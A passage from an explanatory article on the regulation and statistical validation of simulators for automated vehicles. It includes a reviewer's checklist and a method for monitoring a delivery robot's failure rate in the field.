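The regulation requires a comparison with real-world data but sets no numerical standard for it. Manufacturers choose the validation scenarios, the measures (such as detection rate or when the vehicle starts to brake) and the required level of agreement, which they must justify for the purpose of the test. The approval authority must assess the documents and may also carry out physical tests of the toolchain. The regulation is more specific about driving tests, one of which requires the vehicle ahead to brake at 6 metres per second squared or more.

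Manufacturers must also add safety margins that depend on the uncertainty in the simulated results, but the regulation gives no formula or confidence level for them. A manufacturer could therefore justify a tolerance of two percentage points for one purpose and then cite the same simulator to support a 0.1% failure rate. The regulation also allows results from earlier credibility assessments to carry over, so reviewers should check whether those results still apply.

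*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It left the credibility assessment unchanged and added requirements for automated valet parking, to prepare for approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers.

In June 2026 the UN adopted a set of rules that includes UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, says in its post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that the regulation takes effect in January 2027. Manufacturers have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative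 explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

A companion UN text, a global technical regulation, is for countries that do not use the UN's approval system. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* (London) describes the draft of this text from a simulation vendor's viewpoint. Manufacturers would have to document numerical errors and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft sets no accuracy threshold, but the quality of the simulation has to be proportionate to the risk. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country still has to take the text through its own national process after a UN vote.

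Assessors can also run confirmatory tests, which may be virtual. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), virtual tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Another text on the site describes assessors varying a test, for example its starting conditions or parameter ranges, to verify that the manufacturer's evidence is representative. This check is useful because a manufacturer can't tune its simulator to conditions it doesn't know in advance.

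More specific standards may follow. UN working groups are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration published guidance on the credibility of computational models for medical devices. It is not binding, and it covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, not machine learning. It recommends stronger evidence when a model has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision would do more harm. Device makers can compare a model with laboratory, animal or clinical results, and they have to justify their criteria for agreement.

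### A reviewer's checklist

- Did developers tune the simulator on the cases that validate it? Compare the date of its last change with the dates of the real trials. If developers changed it after seeing the results, the measured gap is probably too small.
- Does the gap come from the same versions of the system, its sensors and the simulator? Every result should carry all the version numbers.
- Who chose the real cases? Ask for the full list and the random draw. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for consumers, Euro NCAP (2025) shows in its protocol for virtual testing, selects at random which of a manufacturer's virtual results to check physically.
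- Did any cases drop out? If the delivery company had skipped five of its 100 trips because of heavy rain and failed on 12 of the others, the failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from 12% to 17%.
- Does the argument use one confidence level twice? Adding two 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence. If a company states a separate 95% cap for each of five districts, it can guarantee only 75% confidence that all five are right. Using 99% for each would bring this back to 95%.
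- Does the argument present an average as a guarantee for each condition? If a tenth of orders are on hills, a 17.6% cap is compatible with the robot failing on every hill. A promise about hills needs its own bound, with enough real trips on hills.
- Did the company choose the bound after computing several? Picking the lowest of several 95% caps gives less than 95% confidence. A dated plan shows which one the company meant to use.

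The company usually needs new real trials if the simulator was tuned on the validation cases, the versions don't match, or someone picked the cases by hand. It can often correct a confidence level by recalculating it, and it can replace an unsupported guarantee for each condition with a claim about the average across conditions.

### Monitor the field and recalibrate

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and certain other safety problems within a month. They must also report yearly on performance in the field and show that it is consistent with their assessment before launch. A yearly comparison would be too slow for the delivery company, whose claim expires after three months.

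The company could instead review the film of 100 randomly chosen trips each month. It should not rely on complaints, because few people will report a brushed hedge. If the employee beside the robot stops it just before a contact, the company should count the trip as a failure, both in this review and in the paired trials, because otherwise the robot will look safer than it is.

The company also needs an alarm level. If the true failure rate stays at the estimated 11%, the chance of 18 or more failures in a month's sample is about 2%. If the rate doubles to 22%, that chance is about 86%, so 18 failures would be a reasonable level. But over 12 months at 11%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Raising the level to 20 failures reduces this to about 7%, but it also reduces the chance of detecting a doubled rate in the first month to about 72%.

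Some failures are reported late. Suppose a scratch on a parked car also counts as a failure, only the car's owner notices it, and owners' reports arrive evenly over the two weeks after a trip. The scratch rate for the last four weeks would then be about a quarter too low, because only half of the scratches from the last two weeks would have been reported. The company should therefore leave out trips less than two weeks old.

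The drawback is a slower warning. If the robots get worse on the first day of a monthly sample, the complete results arrive about six weeks later, after about 8,400 more trips at 200 trips a day.

Information about operating conditions arrives much sooner. The company can see on the same day how many trips involved heavy rain, steep slopes or new streets, and how many were outside the simulator's validity domain. These figures can show that the representativeness claim no longer holds, although they don't measure failures. The company can decide in advance to restrict the service if too many trips are outside the domain.

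Engineers can recalibrate a prediction region by replacing the oldest calibration cases with newly labelled ones from the field. Suppose they send five cases a day for labelling, each label takes two weeks to arrive, and they use the latest 99 labelled cases. The oldest of these will be about five weeks old, so the threshold will lag behind any change in conditions. A shorter window would respond faster, but coverage would vary more by chance.

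For a failure rate, the monthly reviews can also supply new paired trials. The reviewed trips are a random sample of real trips, so the company only has to simulate them to update its estimate of the gap. After an alarm, it should find the cause before recalculating anything, because combining trips from before and after a change gives an average of two failure rates, which may not match the rate in either period. If the company fixes the robot, it has to base the new cap on trips driven after the fix.
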